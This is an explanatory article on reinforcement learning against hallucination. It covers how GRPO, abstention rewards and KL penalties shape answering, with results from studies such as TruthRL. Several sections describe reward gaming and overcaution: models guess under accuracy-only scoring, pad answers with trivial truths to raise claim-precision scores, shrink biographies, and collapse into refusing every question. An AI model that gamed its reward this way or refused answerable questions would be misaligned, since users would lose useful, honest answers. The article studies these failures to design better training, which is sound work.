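# Reinforcement Learning Against Hallucination: Rewards for Short Answers and Refusals, and the Errors They Leave in Long Answers

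## What counts as a hallucination and how reinforcement learning scores an answer

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers call a statement it writes a hallucination when the statement reads well but is false or unsupported. Reinforcement learning is one way to train a model to produce fewer of them. The model writes an answer, a scoring rule turns the answer into a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Many groups have tried this since 2024, mostly on questions with short answers, largely because short answers are easy to score.

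If a model answers "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" with "Austen", a program can compare that word with a stored reference answer and return a one or a zero. If the request is "Write a biography of Jane Austen", the reply might make twenty separate claims about her birth in 1775, her family, her novels and her death in Winchester. Nineteen could be true and one false, such as the claim that *Emma* carried her name on its title page, when she published it anonymously.

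That second reply can't be scored against a stored reference text, because good biographies of Austen select different facts. The scorer has to break the reply into claims and check each one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, uses a language model to split each sentence into checkable claims (a sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag becomes three). It then finds the five Wikipedia passages closest to each claim and uses a language model to judge whether they support it. Each step can go wrong. On short answers, the *HalluLens* judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) was right about correctness 95.56% of the time. If a judge were equally accurate on each of the twenty claims in the Austen biography, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all twenty right only about 40% of the time.

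Even with a judge that labels every claim correctly, there are different ways to turn those labels into a reward. An answer with 19 correct claims out of 20 could earn 0.95, or it could earn zero because it contains an error. Neither choice settles whether a safe biography of five claims should earn a higher reward than the longer answer.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The usual division of hallucinations into two kinds comes from work on summarisation and translation, where the model always has a source text. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, called a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In their example of an intrinsic hallucination, a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, when the source gives 2019. In their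 extrinsic example, a summary of another article, on COVID-19 vaccines, adds that China has already started clinical trials, which may well be true but is not in the article. Ji and colleagues note that such additions can be helpful, though most of the literature treats them with caution.

These definitions are harder to apply when someone asks a chatbot a question without supplying a document, because it is unclear what counts as the source. In the work on question answering that Ji and colleagues reviewed, world knowledge took the place of the source, so a plainly wrong answer counted as intrinsic. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, still label answers this way. If a model is asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and names Charles Dickens, it commits an intrinsic hallucination in their scheme. If it names Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript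 in 1797, the hallucination is extrinsic even if the date is right, because the reference answer contains nothing about the manuscript.

Bang and colleagues define the two terms differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. "Dickens", given from memory, therefore becomes extrinsic. They also count any content that the input does not support as intrinsic, so an unsupported addition to a summary, the standard case of extrinsic hallucination in 2022, becomes intrinsic. A reader who applies one paper's labels to another can take the findings to mean the opposite.

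Definitions also differ on how hallucination relates to truth. Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality, which they define as correctness about the world. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 where the most recent Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is false, since the games were in Paris, but it agrees with the training data, so by their definition it is not a hallucination. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 games in Cape Town and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the games did take place there.

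Papers on training seldom follow this definition consistently. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, define extrinsic hallucination relative to training data, much as *HalluLens* does, but their training reward comes from checking answers against web pages. The stale Olympics answer would fail that check. They probably use web pages for convenience, since few people can search all of a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, describe extrinsic hallucinations as flawed internal knowledge, and include both fabrications and real facts wrongly connected, such as an event placed at the wrong time.

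Huang (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, avoids the confusion by sorting errors into failures of factuality (against the world) and failures of faithfulness (against the instructions or the supplied text). The older terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", are still in use. The choice of terms affects what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes. Most reinforcement-learning work fits the following usage, whatever its formal definitions. An extrinsic hallucination is a false or unsupportable statement about the world that the model makes from memory. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the prompt or a supplied document, or isn't supported by it. True additions from memory no longer count as hallucinations unless the task was to stick to the document. This matches the narrower sense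 that *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) had already found in recent work on language models.

### From a reward to a changed model

Most of the experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. A raw reward is hard to learn from, because a score of 0.5 may be good for a hard question and poor for an easy one. Older methods trained a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops that network. The model answers the same prompt several times (64 times in *DeepSeekMath*), and the group's average serves as the expectation. For answer number *i* in a group of *G*, with reward *r*, the advantage is

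$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm also clips each update, so that one batch of answers cannot move the model very far.

Suppose a model answers an obscure trivia question eight times, and gets it right twice, with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question teaches nothing. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, so that such a group does not cause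 a division by zero.)

A three-level reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an abstention ("I don't know") and 0 for a wrong answer. If seven of the eight replies are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention has an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so when a group has only two distinct rewards, the advantages depend on which reward is higher, regardless of the gap between them. The size of the abstention reward affects the advantages only when a group contains correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Without the middle level, an abstention earns nothing while a guess might earn a point, so the model has an incentive to guess.

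This method works well for short answers, because the words being scored are nearly the same as the words that need to change. It works less well for a biography. Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and *FIPO* (2026) stresses that it does so regardless of what each token contributed. If the reward is the share of true claims, the Austen biography earns 0.95. If the other biographies in the group average 0.85, this one is above average, so the update makes all of it more likely, including the false claim about *Emma*. If the reward is instead one for an answer without errors and zero otherwise, the biography earns zero. If any other answer in the group earned one, the update then makes the nineteen true claims less likely along with the false one.

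Repetition makes the method work. Over many groups, false claims should appear more often in answers that score below their group's average. True claims should not, so the updates that make them more or less likely roughly cancel. But this is a slow and noisy way to find one false sentence in twenty. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer variant, process supervision, which scores each reasoning step separately but needs a scorer good enough to judge individual steps.

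The remaining part of the objective is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training maximises the reward minus a coefficient β times the divergence between the current model and a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was when training started. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token. With ρ for the probability that the reference model gives a token, divided by the probability that the current model gives it, the estimate is

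$$\rho - \log \rho - 1$$

This is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. For a token whose probability has doubled, it is about 0.19, which becomes a penalty of less than 0.01 when multiplied by the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The penalty is small, but it applies to every token of every answer.

The KL penalty was meant to stop a model from over-exploiting flaws in the reward. It is particularly important for hallucination because a reward that counts only errors gives the same score to a full, accurate biography and a single safe sentence. The penalty is then the only term that keeps the model close to its earlier length and level of detail. *AgentMath* (2025), a project on mathematical reasoning, omits the penalty to leave more room for exploration, following a popular variant of GRPO called DAPO. Wang and colleagues also omit it, while Chen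 and colleagues keep it and treat β as a setting that needs careful tuning. Two studies that both report training "with GRPO" can therefore differ in whether they include the term that guards against terse answers.

### The tests and what they count

A few tests recur in this literature. The first three below call for short answers. FActScore and LongFact call for long answers written closed-book, meaning from stored knowledge without documents or search. FACTS Grounding calls for long answers based on a document.

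- TriviaQA is a large collection of trivia questions with reference answers, accompanied by search results that can serve as evidence.
- PopQA consists of short questions about named people, places and works, from the famous to the obscure.
- SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built by collecting questions adversarially against GPT-4, has a single indisputable answer to each question.
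- FActScore, from *FActScore* (2023), measures the share of claims in a generated biography that a knowledge source, normally Wikipedia, supports.
- LongFact is a set of requests for detailed accounts of many subjects (38 topics in the part that *FactAlign* (2024) uses), with each claim in the reply checked by search.
- FACTS Grounding supplies a document and a question, and the whole answer has to rest on the document. In the set-up that *Thomson* (2026) describes, the context runs to as many as 32,000 tokens and the score combines three judge models.

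Biographies became the standard long task because, according to *OpenFActScore* (2025), they contain little opinion or vagueness, and Wikipedia covers enough people to check them. To validate the automatic score, human annotators took biographies of 183 Wikipedia entities, corrected lists of claims that a language model had drafted, and then checked each claim.

SimpleQA grades replies that are neither right nor wrong as "not attempted". The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) apply this grade to refusals and to replies too vague to make a factual claim. A model can therefore avoid an "incorrect" grade by answering vaguely as well as by admitting that it doesn't know.

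"Hallucination rate" is a phrase to read carefully. For short answers, Chen and colleagues take it as the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Bang and colleagues leave out the questions that the model declined, and divide wrong answers by attempted ones. On their own short-answer test, 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia, the two conventions give very different pictures:

| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of all (computed) |
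|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 8.7% | 48.4% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 31.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 52.6% | 45.2% | 43.3% |

Of the three models, the small Llama model has the lowest hallucination rate over all questions because it declines to answer five in six, but it has the highest rate over the questions it attempts. Work on training more often reports the rate over all questions, which is meaningful only alongside the number of correct answers.

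For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong, so it isn't directly comparable to the rate for short answers, which is the share of questions answered wrongly. Before any of their training, Chen and colleagues measured rates of 71.2% on PopQA and 76.2% on biographies for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. It gave wrong answers to about seven in ten PopQA questions, while about three in four claims in its biographies were wrong, mixed in with true ones.

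A model can also improve its long-answer rate by declining more often or writing less, because *FActScore* averages only over prompts that the model answers and measures precision without recall. LongFact's usual metric, F1 at K, is meant to correct this. It defines recall as the number of true claims divided by a target K, capped at one, and takes the harmonic mean of recall and precision. With K at 32, the Austen biography has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.73. A biography of five claims, all true, has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.27. The choice of K is a judgement about how much a reader wants to be told. *FactAlign* asks the model for as many details as possible and sets K at 100, which heavily penalises short answers.

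### The claim of a gap

In December 2025, Wang and colleagues criticized earlier work that used reinforcement learning against hallucination. They wrote that it often relied on "highly restrictive methods", such as keeping outputs short or having the model refuse to answer. They argued that these methods could correct only factual errors and flaws in a model's internal knowledge, which left "a notable research gap in addressing extrinsic hallucinations".

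They cite three earlier works. A paper by Song, Shi and Zhao on what they call the hallucination tax of reinforcement finetuning supplied a set of deliberately unanswerable mathematics problems. BARREL is a method for making reasoning models recognise the limits of what they know. The third, *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), fits the description only partly. Its reward grades a short final answer, with +2 for a correct one, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong one. But KnowRL also splits the model's preceding chain of reasoning into single facts, checks them against a knowledge base, and adds the share that pass to the reward. It therefore checks a long text claim by claim, but that text is the reasoning, not the answer. The paper's hallucination tests are all question-answering sets, not biographies or essays.

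The larger problem is that Wang and colleagues contradict their own definition. They define extrinsic hallucinations as flawed internal knowledge, then fault the earlier methods for addressing only internal knowledge and conclude that those methods left out extrinsic hallucination. By their definition, a model that answers "Dickens" from memory has made an extrinsic error, and rewarding "Austen" or "I don't know" over "Dickens" trains against that error.

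A narrower reading, that the gap concerns the form of the answer, does hold together. On this reading, training on short answers addresses extrinsic errors when they are the whole reply, but may not address the same kind of error when it appears among nineteen true claims. Wang and colleagues come close to this reading in their list of contributions, where they describe earlier work as restricted to short factual answers or simple refusal. But their reference list includes *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Xilun Chen and others, August 2025), which had already applied reinforcement learning to long answers with a score built from individual claims. At most, the gap applies to short-answer and refusal methods, not to all work before December 2025.

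Put this way, the claim can be tested. If it is correct, a model trained only on short questions and refusals should keep making false claims at about the same rate as before when asked for a biography of Jane Austen. If the caution carries over to long answers, the rate should fall, and counting the true claims will show whether the model has become more accurate or just writes less.

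## What the mathematics of the reward predicts

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly. Let the reward be *c* for a correct answer, *a* for an abstention and *w* for a wrong answer. Answering earns *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average, and abstaining earns *a* for certain. Answering therefore earns more when

$$p > \frac{a - w}{c - w}$$

A model that maximises its expected reward answers above this threshold and abstains below it. The threshold depends only on the relative spacing of the three rewards, so adding a constant to all of them or doubling them all does not change it.

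Accuracy-only scoring gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so the threshold is 0 and a guess with any chance of being right beats "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 0.5. The earlier GRPO example gives 1, 0.1 and 0 for the same three outcomes, so its threshold is only 0.1. Under that reward, a model that is 15% sure of a date earns more on average by stating it than by abstaining, although it will be wrong 85% of the time.

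| Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | accuracy-only scoring |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | the earlier GRPO example |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | Wei and colleagues |
| +2 | +1 | −1 | 0.67 | KnowRL's reward for the final answer |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Chen and colleagues, on short questions |

The last row follows from an all-or-nothing reward. Chen and colleagues give 1 to any reply in which their judge finds no factual error, including "I don't know." Answering therefore never earns more than abstaining, however confident the model is, and only the KL penalty keeps the model answering.

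One experiment allows a rough check of the rule. Wei and colleagues also trained versions of TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. As the threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8% of questions, and abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but their sizes fit less well. In the first step, the added abstentions should have replaced answers with a 25% to 50% chance of being right, but the net changes imply about 13%. In the second step, they imply about 63%, within the predicted 50% to 75%. The models were trained separately, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

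### Why models guess

The best-known argument for changing the scoring comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which compares language models to students sitting an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because an abstention always scores zero and at least one other response has some chance of scoring one. If two models know the same facts, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that admits when it is unsure. The paper argues that most benchmarks are graded this way, so tuning models to do well on them teaches the models to guess.

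Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With these values the formula gives

$$\frac{t/(1-t)}{1 + t/(1-t)} = t$$

The penalty should be 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. The paper gives 2 for 0.75, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.

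Stating the threshold matters because a fixed reward trains a model to a single level of caution. A reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer suits someone for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but not a doctor checking a dose. With the threshold in the prompt, one model could in principle be the best choice for both. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar training method by Wu and others, in which the user supplies a risk level *t* and abstention earns 2*t* − 1. If right and wrong answers earn the usual +1 and −1, as they presumably do, the threshold equals *t*.

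Test scores explain why a model would keep guessing, but not why its guesses are false in the first place. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved that a model will invent facts even if its training text contains no errors. Their result concerns arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much of the world's supply the data missed. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often statements occur in real text, has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has never seen. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In outline,

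$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that receive questions and may abstain. They expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once.

Neither paper concludes that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a badly calibrated predictor of ordinary text. Post-training can trade some calibration for fewer falsehoods, and the rewards in the table above are intended to do this.

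### What GRPO does with a mixed group

The threshold rule assumes a known *p*, while GRPO works from a handful of sampled replies. Suppose a model replies eight times to one question, with one correct answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers. Under +1, 0 and −1, the rewards have a mean of −0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.70. The advantages are

- correct answer: (1 + 0.375) / 0.70 ≈ +1.98
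- each abstention: (0 + 0.375) / 0.70 ≈ +0.54
- each wrong answer: (−1 + 0.375) / 0.70 ≈ −0.90

GRPO makes abstaining more likely whenever a group's wrong answers outnumber its correct ones, even if the group contains a correct answer. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, the group's mean reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. The mean is negative in such a group, so an abstention, which earns zero, is above it. This contradicts Wei and colleagues, who class every group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as one that penalises abstention.

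The same reasoning works for any three rewards. Abstentions move the group's mean reward towards *a* but never past it, so an abstention scores above the mean exactly when the attempted answers average less than *a*. GRPO therefore applies the threshold rule with the group's success rate on attempted answers in place of *p*. In the example, one attempt in five is correct, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so abstentions get a positive advantage. With rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, each abstention in the same eight replies gets an advantage of about −0.20, because one in five is above the new threshold of 0.1.

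Eight replies give only a rough estimate of *p*, the model's chance of being right. If that chance is 40% on each of five attempts, correct answers will outnumber wrong ones in about 32% of groups. In those groups, GRPO will push the model towards answering even though *p* is below the threshold. The correct answer also has the largest advantage in the group, so repeated training on one question may teach the model the answer. The threshold rule does not cover this possibility because it treats *p* as fixed.

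In GRPO, changing the reward for abstention also changes the advantages of other answers in the group, which Pan and colleagues call the coupling problem. To encourage abstention more strongly on hard questions, they considered a reward of 1 minus twice the group's success rate, which would be 0.6 in the group above. This raises the group's mean reward and lowers the correct answer's advantage from 1.98 to 1.34, so the model learns less from correct answers on hard questions, where they are rare. Their method, TIAR, leaves the rewards unchanged and adds the 0.6 to the abstention's advantage afterwards. The abstention's advantage then rises from 0.54 to 1.14, while the correct answer's stays at 1.98.

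These rewards can teach abstention only if the starting model already says "I don't know" at least occasionally. A group of eight wrong answers still produces no update, a problem called advantage collapse (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026).

### How a penalty can silence a model

Training can also make a model abstain too often. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) accept that a rational agent would follow the threshold rule, but show that gradual training does not necessarily produce this behavior.

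Consider a model that answers 88% of questions and gets 40% of those answers right. With a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, it averages about −0.18 per question. Refusing everything would earn 0, and with a β of 0.04 the KL penalty would be only about 0.085, so total refusal scores better than the starting model. Answering selectively would score better still, but training may not find it. If one shared internal signal determines whether the model answers each question, training on the many questions it gets wrong can also make it less likely to answer the ones it would get right.

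The KL penalty should pull the model back, but it weakens along with the push from the reward. Che and colleagues show that both are proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of answering. At a 1% answer rate, that factor is about 4% of its maximum. The model still almost never answers, but training appears to be making progress because the average reward climbs from a negative number towards zero.

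In their experiment, the penalty made a model with 1.5 billion parameters stop answering within ten training steps, even on questions it could demonstrably still solve. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters eventually began answering again. Their proof covers simplified models with a bounded shared signal, and they say that an ordinary transformer falls outside their extension to full text. If the model can adjust its decision on each question separately, it does not collapse this way and settles near the threshold rule.

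GRPO also distorts the threshold when most replies in a group are abstentions. If seven replies out of eight are abstentions, the remaining answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to set the threshold at 0.82, but in groups like this one GRPO encourages any answer with a chance of being right above 0.5.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence. Its reward is 1 minus the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong). The expected reward is highest when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. Whoever deploys the model then sets the confidence threshold for abstaining.

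### The optimum under a KL penalty

For rewards that make abstaining as good as answering, and for long answers, the KL penalty largely decides the outcome. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives the reply *y* to some prompt. Training looks for new probabilities *q*(*y*) that maximise

$$\sum_y q(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot help, so *r*(*y*) − β log(*q*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must be equal for all replies. Solving for *q* gives

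$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this optimum is unique, and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) derives the same formula. Replies with equal rewards keep their relative odds. If one reply earns a full point more than another, training multiplies its relative odds by *e* to the power 1/β, which is about 70 billion at a β of 0.04.

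The formula shows what happens when abstention earns as much as a correct answer. Take a model that starts by answering 98% of the time and can't tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones. Its odds of abstaining start at 1 to 49, and training multiplies them by *e* to the power (1 − *p*)/β. The odds become even at

$$p = 1 - \beta \ln 49$$

With a β of 0.04, the model should mostly answer only when its confidence exceeds 84%. With a β of 0.001, which Chen and colleagues used for their 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold rises to 99.6%. Their trained model answered much more readily than this, and was right on only 40.2% of the PopQA questions it answered. Training evidently stopped far short of the optimum, and Chen and colleagues ended it early if the score on any benchmark of general ability fell by more than 10%. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes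 the balance between reward and penalty from group to group. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than its result.

### Why an all-or-nothing reward favours short answers

When the prompt asks for a biography and the reward is again all-or-nothing, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model as β shrinks. Sampling from it is like sampling from the starting model and throwing away every answer that contains an error. The error-free answers keep their original relative odds. Chen and colleagues give a similar theoretical result, which they say helps explain why their method preserves a model's other abilities.

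But the filter changes the mix of lengths, because long answers fail more often. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, five claims are all true 77% of the time and twenty claims only 36% of the time. Suppose half of the starting model's biographies have five claims and half have twenty. After filtering, 68% of the biographies have five claims. If each claim has only an 80% chance of being true, 97% of the filtered biographies have five claims.

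Long answers also provide little training signal when each claim has an 80% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, a twenty-claim biography is free of them about 1.2% of the time, so 91% of groups of eight such biographies would contain no success and produce no update. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model may know one person well and another hardly at all, and this weakens the pressure towards brevity. If all the claims in an answer were true or false together, adding more would not reduce the chance of an error-free answer.

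The pressure exists because adding a claim can only lower the chance that the whole answer passes, while the reward does not penalize leaving it out. Omitting a claim from a long answer is thus like abstaining on a short question when "I don't know" earns the full reward. Again, only the KL penalty keeps doubtful claims in. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the model produced overly short, uninformative replies at a β of 0.001, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Their lay summary's claim that models cannot cheat this reward with vaguer or shorter answers therefore holds only when the KL penalty is strong enough. Even in their main experiment, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, though nearly all the claims lost were false.

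Another weakness of all-or-nothing scoring is that it adds no penalty for further errors once an answer contains one. A biography with one wrong date gets the same zero as a biography with fifteen invented prizes. Kalai and colleagues treat biographies the same way in their framework, counting any response that contains a falsehood as an error, but they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of error.

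Dymetman also doubts that real models reach the filtered model. A network can't set the probability of every possible text separately, so it can only approximate the filtered model, and a small β favours approximations with few errors over those with much variety. He illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate is valid 93% of the time and spreads its probability over the valid outputs much as the filtered model does. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With his numbers, the repetitive candidate scores better on the training objective at any β below about 0.064, and both values of β used by Chen and colleagues are far below that. A model trained to write biographies would then drift towards a few safe patterns.

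### How trivial truths raise the share of true claims

A reward equal to the share of true claims does distinguish one error from fifteen, but the model can easily raise it without removing any errors. If the model adds twenty obviously true statements to the Austen biography, such as that Austen was a person, the score rises from 0.95 to 0.975 (39/40), even though the false claim about *Emma* remains.

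A new claim raises the expected share of true claims only if its chance of being true is higher than the share so far. In a biography that is 95% accurate, adding a useful detail with a 90% chance of being true lowers the expected score, while an answer of one safe sentence earns a perfect 1. The reward therefore favours padding answers with safe claims and leaving out specific details that might be false.

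Chen and colleagues found both habits in models they trained using VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks each one. The models wrote correct but irrelevant statements and replaced details with general remarks. Models rewarded for the share of claims that the retrieved documents did not contradict also drifted towards less relevant truths. Padding doesn't increase an all-or-nothing reward, because adding a trivial truth can't make a failing answer pass.

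Adding up the scores for claims instead of averaging them restores the threshold rule. If each true claim scores 1, each false claim loses λ and an omitted claim scores 0, the model should include a claim when its chance of being true exceeds λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 1, the threshold is one half, the same as for short answers scored +1, 0 and −1. But the twenty trivial truths would then score twenty points. To prevent this, the reward would have to take into account how much each claim is worth to the reader, which a factual check alone doesn't measure.

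### Whether a model can sense its chance of being right

These thresholds are useful only if the model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 10% chance on the rest. If it can tell the two halves apart, rewards of +1, 0 and −1 lead it to answer the first half and abstain on the second, and only 5% of all questions end in a wrong answer. If it can't, every question appears to have a 50% chance of being answered correctly. Answering everything and refusing everything then earn the same average reward of zero, and a slightly larger penalty for errors leads the model to refuse everything. The reward is the same in both cases, so a failed experiment may reflect the model's poor sense of its own knowledge rather than a badly chosen reward.

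There is some evidence that models have a sense of uncertainty. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected false statements from a model's internal activations, its token probabilities or its replies to follow-up questions. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model assigned to an option closely matched how often that option was right, but the match was worse afterwards. A sense of uncertainty can therefore be present in the starting model but harder to detect after training.

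The reward also has to be accurate. If a judge model accepts 10% of wrong answers as correct, the effective threshold for answering with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 falls from 0.5 to about 0.44, and the model learns to guess slightly more often than the designer intended. Some replies don't fit the three categories. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" to a question about a date, which is neither a full answer nor an abstention. They call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a false trichotomy, though an improvement on grading with only two categories.

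The threshold rule for short answers covers only the choice between answering a whole question and declining it. Short questions seldom need any other option. In almost every sentence of a biography, however, a careful writer may need to say less without declining altogether, such as by giving the decade when the year is uncertain or leaving out a doubtful prize. To do the same, a model trained on the short-answer choice would have to apply its estimate of uncertainty to each claim as it writes, and the short-answer reward doesn't require this.

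## Training experiments on short factual answers

The forerunner of these experiments is reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) adapted in *Rejection Improves Reliability* from the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences. In that procedure, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Xu and colleagues instead generated the pairs automatically, based on what the chatbot knew, and included "I don't know" as a reply so that the reward model could learn to prefer a refusal to an error. They then trained the chatbot with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Because the reward model has no reference answer, it can only estimate whether a refusal was called for. Most later groups dropped the reward model and graded each reply against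 a reference answer.

### A three-level reward on four question sets

The fullest test of this approach is TruthRL by Wei and colleagues, which uses a ternary reward of +1, 0 or −1. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages. They tested the models on CRAG and on three datasets not used in training: NaturalQuestions (NQ), which collects questions people typed into a search engine; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts; and MuSiQue, whose questions take several linked steps to answer. A larger Llama model compared each answer with the reference answer.

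The table gives averages over the four sets when the models had no documents to read, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Llama wrong | Llama correct | Qwen wrong | Qwen correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 32.1 | 61.4 | 22.7 |
| Supervised, on reference answers | 75.2 | 24.8 | 78.7 | 21.3 |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 33.5 | 19.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Knowledge feedback | 34.7 | 24.9 | 39.1 | 16.5 |
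| Accuracy-only reinforcement learning | 63.3 | 36.7 | 70.6 | 28.6 |
| Ternary reward | 20.5 | 31.0 | 12.9 | 18.6 |

These wrong answers came from memory, so they are extrinsic hallucinations in the usual sense. The ternary reward cut Llama's hallucination rate by more than half, while Llama lost about one correct answer per hundred questions. Qwen's hallucination rate fell further, but Qwen lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers.

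Supervised training on the reference answers increased errors in both models. Wei and colleagues suggest that teaching a model to state answers it doesn't know encourages it to answer beyond its knowledge. Accuracy-only reinforcement learning produced the most correct answers, but also more wrong answers than before training, because the models almost stopped abstaining. For the supervised method with abstentions, the researchers had each model try every training question 256 times and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if every attempt failed. Trained this way, Qwen made slightly fewer errors than under the ternary reward, but gave only about half as many correct answers.

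A model can reduce its errors just by abstaining at random, so it matters which answers it gives up. Llama abstained on 14.8% of questions before training with the ternary reward and on 48.5% afterwards. Before training, it was right on 38% of the questions it answered. If it had chosen the new abstentions at random from those questions, its accuracy would have dropped by about 12.7 points, but it dropped by only 1.1. Qwen's accuracy would have dropped by 14.2 points with random abstentions, but it dropped by 4.1. Both models therefore abstained mainly where they would have been wrong. This comparison may somewhat overstate how selective they were. Accuracy-only training raised accuracy by 4.6 points for Llama and 5.9 for Qwen, and if the ternary reward also improved recall, the gain could offset some correct answers lost to abstention.

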